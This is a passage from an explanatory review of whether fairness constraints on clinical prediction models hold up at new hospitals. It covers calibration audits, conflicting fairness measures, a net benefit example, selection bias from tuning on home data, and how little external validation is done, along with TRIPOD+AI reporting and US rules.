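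Feng and colleagues tried this on a model that predicted death within a year from records at a San Francisco hospital. They trained it on 250,000 patients and audited it on random samples of 4,000 to 8,000 others, looking for groups defined by demographic traits. Their test's detection rate reached 100%, more than five times that of the existing tests. Further analysis showed that the model underestimated risk for patients under 60 whose predicted risk was above 40%. A check of average calibration by age, sex and ethnicity could easily have missed this group.

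All these patients came from the hospital that supplied the training data. The test would work the same way at a new hospital. Running it there on both the constrained and unconstrained models would show whether a constraint that balanced the listed groups had left others badly calibrated. But a small hospital may not have 4,000 patients with recorded outcomes. The test may also miss a badly calibrated group, because the models in step 2 may be unable to recognise it. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, for example, random forests were poor at finding the errors of another random forest.

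### Different measures, different answers

Two studies with the same results can disagree about whether a constraint worked if one measured accuracy and the other measured fairness. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of bias in models built from health records. Eight used only general performance measures such as AUROC, which can improve while a gap between groups widens.

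Studies also measure fairness itself in different ways. Matos and colleagues counted 63 measures, 33 of which depend on a cut-off, so changing the cut-off can change the conclusion. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, found that only 14 of 435 papers that measured fairness between groups considered calibration. Equalising error rates often worsens calibration within subgroups, so most studies aren't designed to detect one of its most likely harms.

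A gap can also close because the better-served group does worse. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases in group 1 and 75% in group 2, and a constraint lowers the first figure to 75%. The gap disappears, but nobody benefits. Net benefit, a measure of a model's usefulness for decisions, makes the loss visible:

net benefit = sensitivity × p − false positive rate × (1 − p) × w,

where p is the outcome rate and w is the odds at the cut-off. If 10% of each group have the outcome, the cut-off is 10% (w = 1/9) and the false positive rate is 20%, the constraint lowers net benefit in group 1 from 0.070 to 0.055. That is like missing 15 more cases per 1,000 patients, with no fewer false alarms. Net benefit in group 2 stays at 0.055.

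Conversely, a model that raised the two sensitivities to 95% and 78% would help both groups but widen the gap from 15 points to 17. Matos and colleagues prefer to check whether performance is acceptable in every group rather than pursue equality above all else. Readers can apply either standard if a study reports each group's results at each hospital.

### Tuning at home

Developers choose the strength of a constraint, and often the final model, using home data. This can make the fairness gap seem to grow at a new hospital even when the true gap is the same. Suppose a developer trains 12 versions of a model, each with a true gap of five points at every hospital, and measures each gap with a standard error of three points. If the errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will typically be about one point. If the developer picks that version and a new hospital measures its gap at around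 five points, the gap will appear to have grown by four points.

Versions tested on the same patients share some of their error, so the effect is usually smaller than this. It still biases the difference of differences, because researchers selected only the constrained model for its small gap. They can avoid this bias by measuring the home results on patients whose data they didn't use to choose the model. The study of general and cardiac intensive care units probably didn't do this.

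Results also depend on how researchers choose the model. In the diabetes study, the researchers set the strength of the adversary to maximise overall sensitivity, not fairness, and the fairness results varied with how they split the patients into training and test sets. They suggest that choosing the strength by a fairness measure might give more reliable results. Yang and colleagues chose the settings for their X-ray networks by AUROC in the worst-served group in Boston. A strength that suits Boston may be too weak for a hospital where the link between group and disease has reversed, and stronger than necessary where the link hasn't changed.

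Some of the remaining disagreement arises because studies examine different shifts, and a constraint can only protect against a change that occurs. An equalised odds penalty helped when researchers reversed the link between sex and pneumonia, while robust training had little to correct in American hospital records that barely differed by region.

### How rarely anyone tests a constraint elsewhere

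The September 2026 review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* covers 16 studies of methods for reducing bias and lists four with clear external validation. The table shows what each of the four tested.

| Study | Bias it addressed | External test |
|---|---|---|
| Franchet and colleagues | Differences in slide staining between centres | Breast cancer images from other centres |
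| Yang and colleagues (2024) | Differences between British and Vietnamese hospitals | Hospitals in both countries |
| Kiyasseh and colleagues | Differences between groups of surgeons | Surgical videos from two other hospitals |
| Benčević and colleagues | Skin colour | Each of three image collections in turn, after training on the others |

Only the study by Benčević and colleagues concerns groups of patients, and its model outlines skin lesions instead of predicting risk. The study of British and Vietnamese hospitals described earlier didn't test a new hospital in the sense used here. The review also left out studies that used the Boston intensive care database mainly for technical comparisons, and its search ended in October 2024, so it misses some relevant experiments.

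Larger and more systematic reviews reach much the same conclusion. Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, screened 11,579 records and included 35 studies, all retrospective. They don't count tests at other hospitals, but they found that no team had tested its method in real clinical practice. Chen and colleagues found that four of 15 studies that tried to reduce bias used two sets of health records. At most four therefore moved a model between hospitals, because a team can also develop a separate model on each dataset.

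Liu and colleagues reviewed 467 papers, of which 267 tried to reduce bias. All of them used retrospective data, and 308 used only public datasets. The Boston intensive care database and its chest X-ray counterpart were among the most used, so many apparently separate findings describe patients from the same hospital.

External validation is uncommon outside intensive care too. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* found it in seven of 40 studies, but five of those used later patients from the same institution. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* found it in 20 of 264. None of the 17 studies in *Risk prediction models for postoperative infections in patients with hip fractures* mentioned any method to address fairness.

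In Gadhoumi and colleagues' review, 30 of the 35 studies reported that their method reduced bias, three that it was ineffective and two that it had no effect. Researchers reported success with every method applied before or during training, which is hard to reconcile with the losses Pfohl and colleagues found with training penalties.

Gadhoumi and colleagues suspect publication bias, in which researchers and journals favour positive results. They also found that the studies shared no definition or threshold for success, and that none had consulted patients, clinicians or others about how large a reduction would matter. A success rate of 86% is therefore weak evidence of how often these methods would help at a new hospital.

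### What reporting standards and rules require

The main reporting standard for clinical prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of 27 items that Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, developed through surveys of researchers, clinicians, regulators and patients. Several items bear directly on the problems above. They ask researchers to:

- justify the sample size separately for development and evaluation (item 10);
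- describe any method used to address fairness, and the reasons for it (item 14);
- identify differences between the development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility, outcome and features (item 16), and compare the distributions of important features (item 20c);
- report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups (item 23a);
- describe any updating of the model for particular groups or settings (item 12f) and report the results (item 24).

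A study that followed these items would give readers much of what they need to judge a claim about performance at new hospitals. But TRIPOD+AI governs reporting, and Collins and colleagues state that it doesn't prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model, so researchers can comply fully without testing at a new hospital. No item specifically requires an unconstrained version of the same model, so a paper can meet the standard and still omit two of the four results.

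The federal rule on decision support tools described earlier gives American hospitals some responsibility. It requires them to identify tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, but this doesn't fit image models well, because they can infer some of these traits without being given them. Fairness at a new hospital also depends on the tool's errors there, which hospitals can't determine from a list of its inputs.

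Federal requirements are also becoming narrower, according to Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (November 2026). Runquist argues that health system leaders have the most direct influence because they decide which tools to buy, deploy and monitor. The article offers them a checklist for auditing a tool before purchase, sample contract clauses, and criteria for keeping race or ancestry in a model. For European readers, it maps its recommendations to the European Union's AI Act and the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI.

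Yang and colleagues made a similar case in 2023. At the time, developers assessed how well their own medical AI products worked, and American regulators did not require external validation. Yang and colleagues argued that a model found fair in the developer's tests is not guaranteed to be fair elsewhere, so monitoring each group's results at the hospital that uses the model may be more useful than the developer's assurance. The sample sizes above limit how much a single small hospital can learn this way. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that mainly serve poorer patients.
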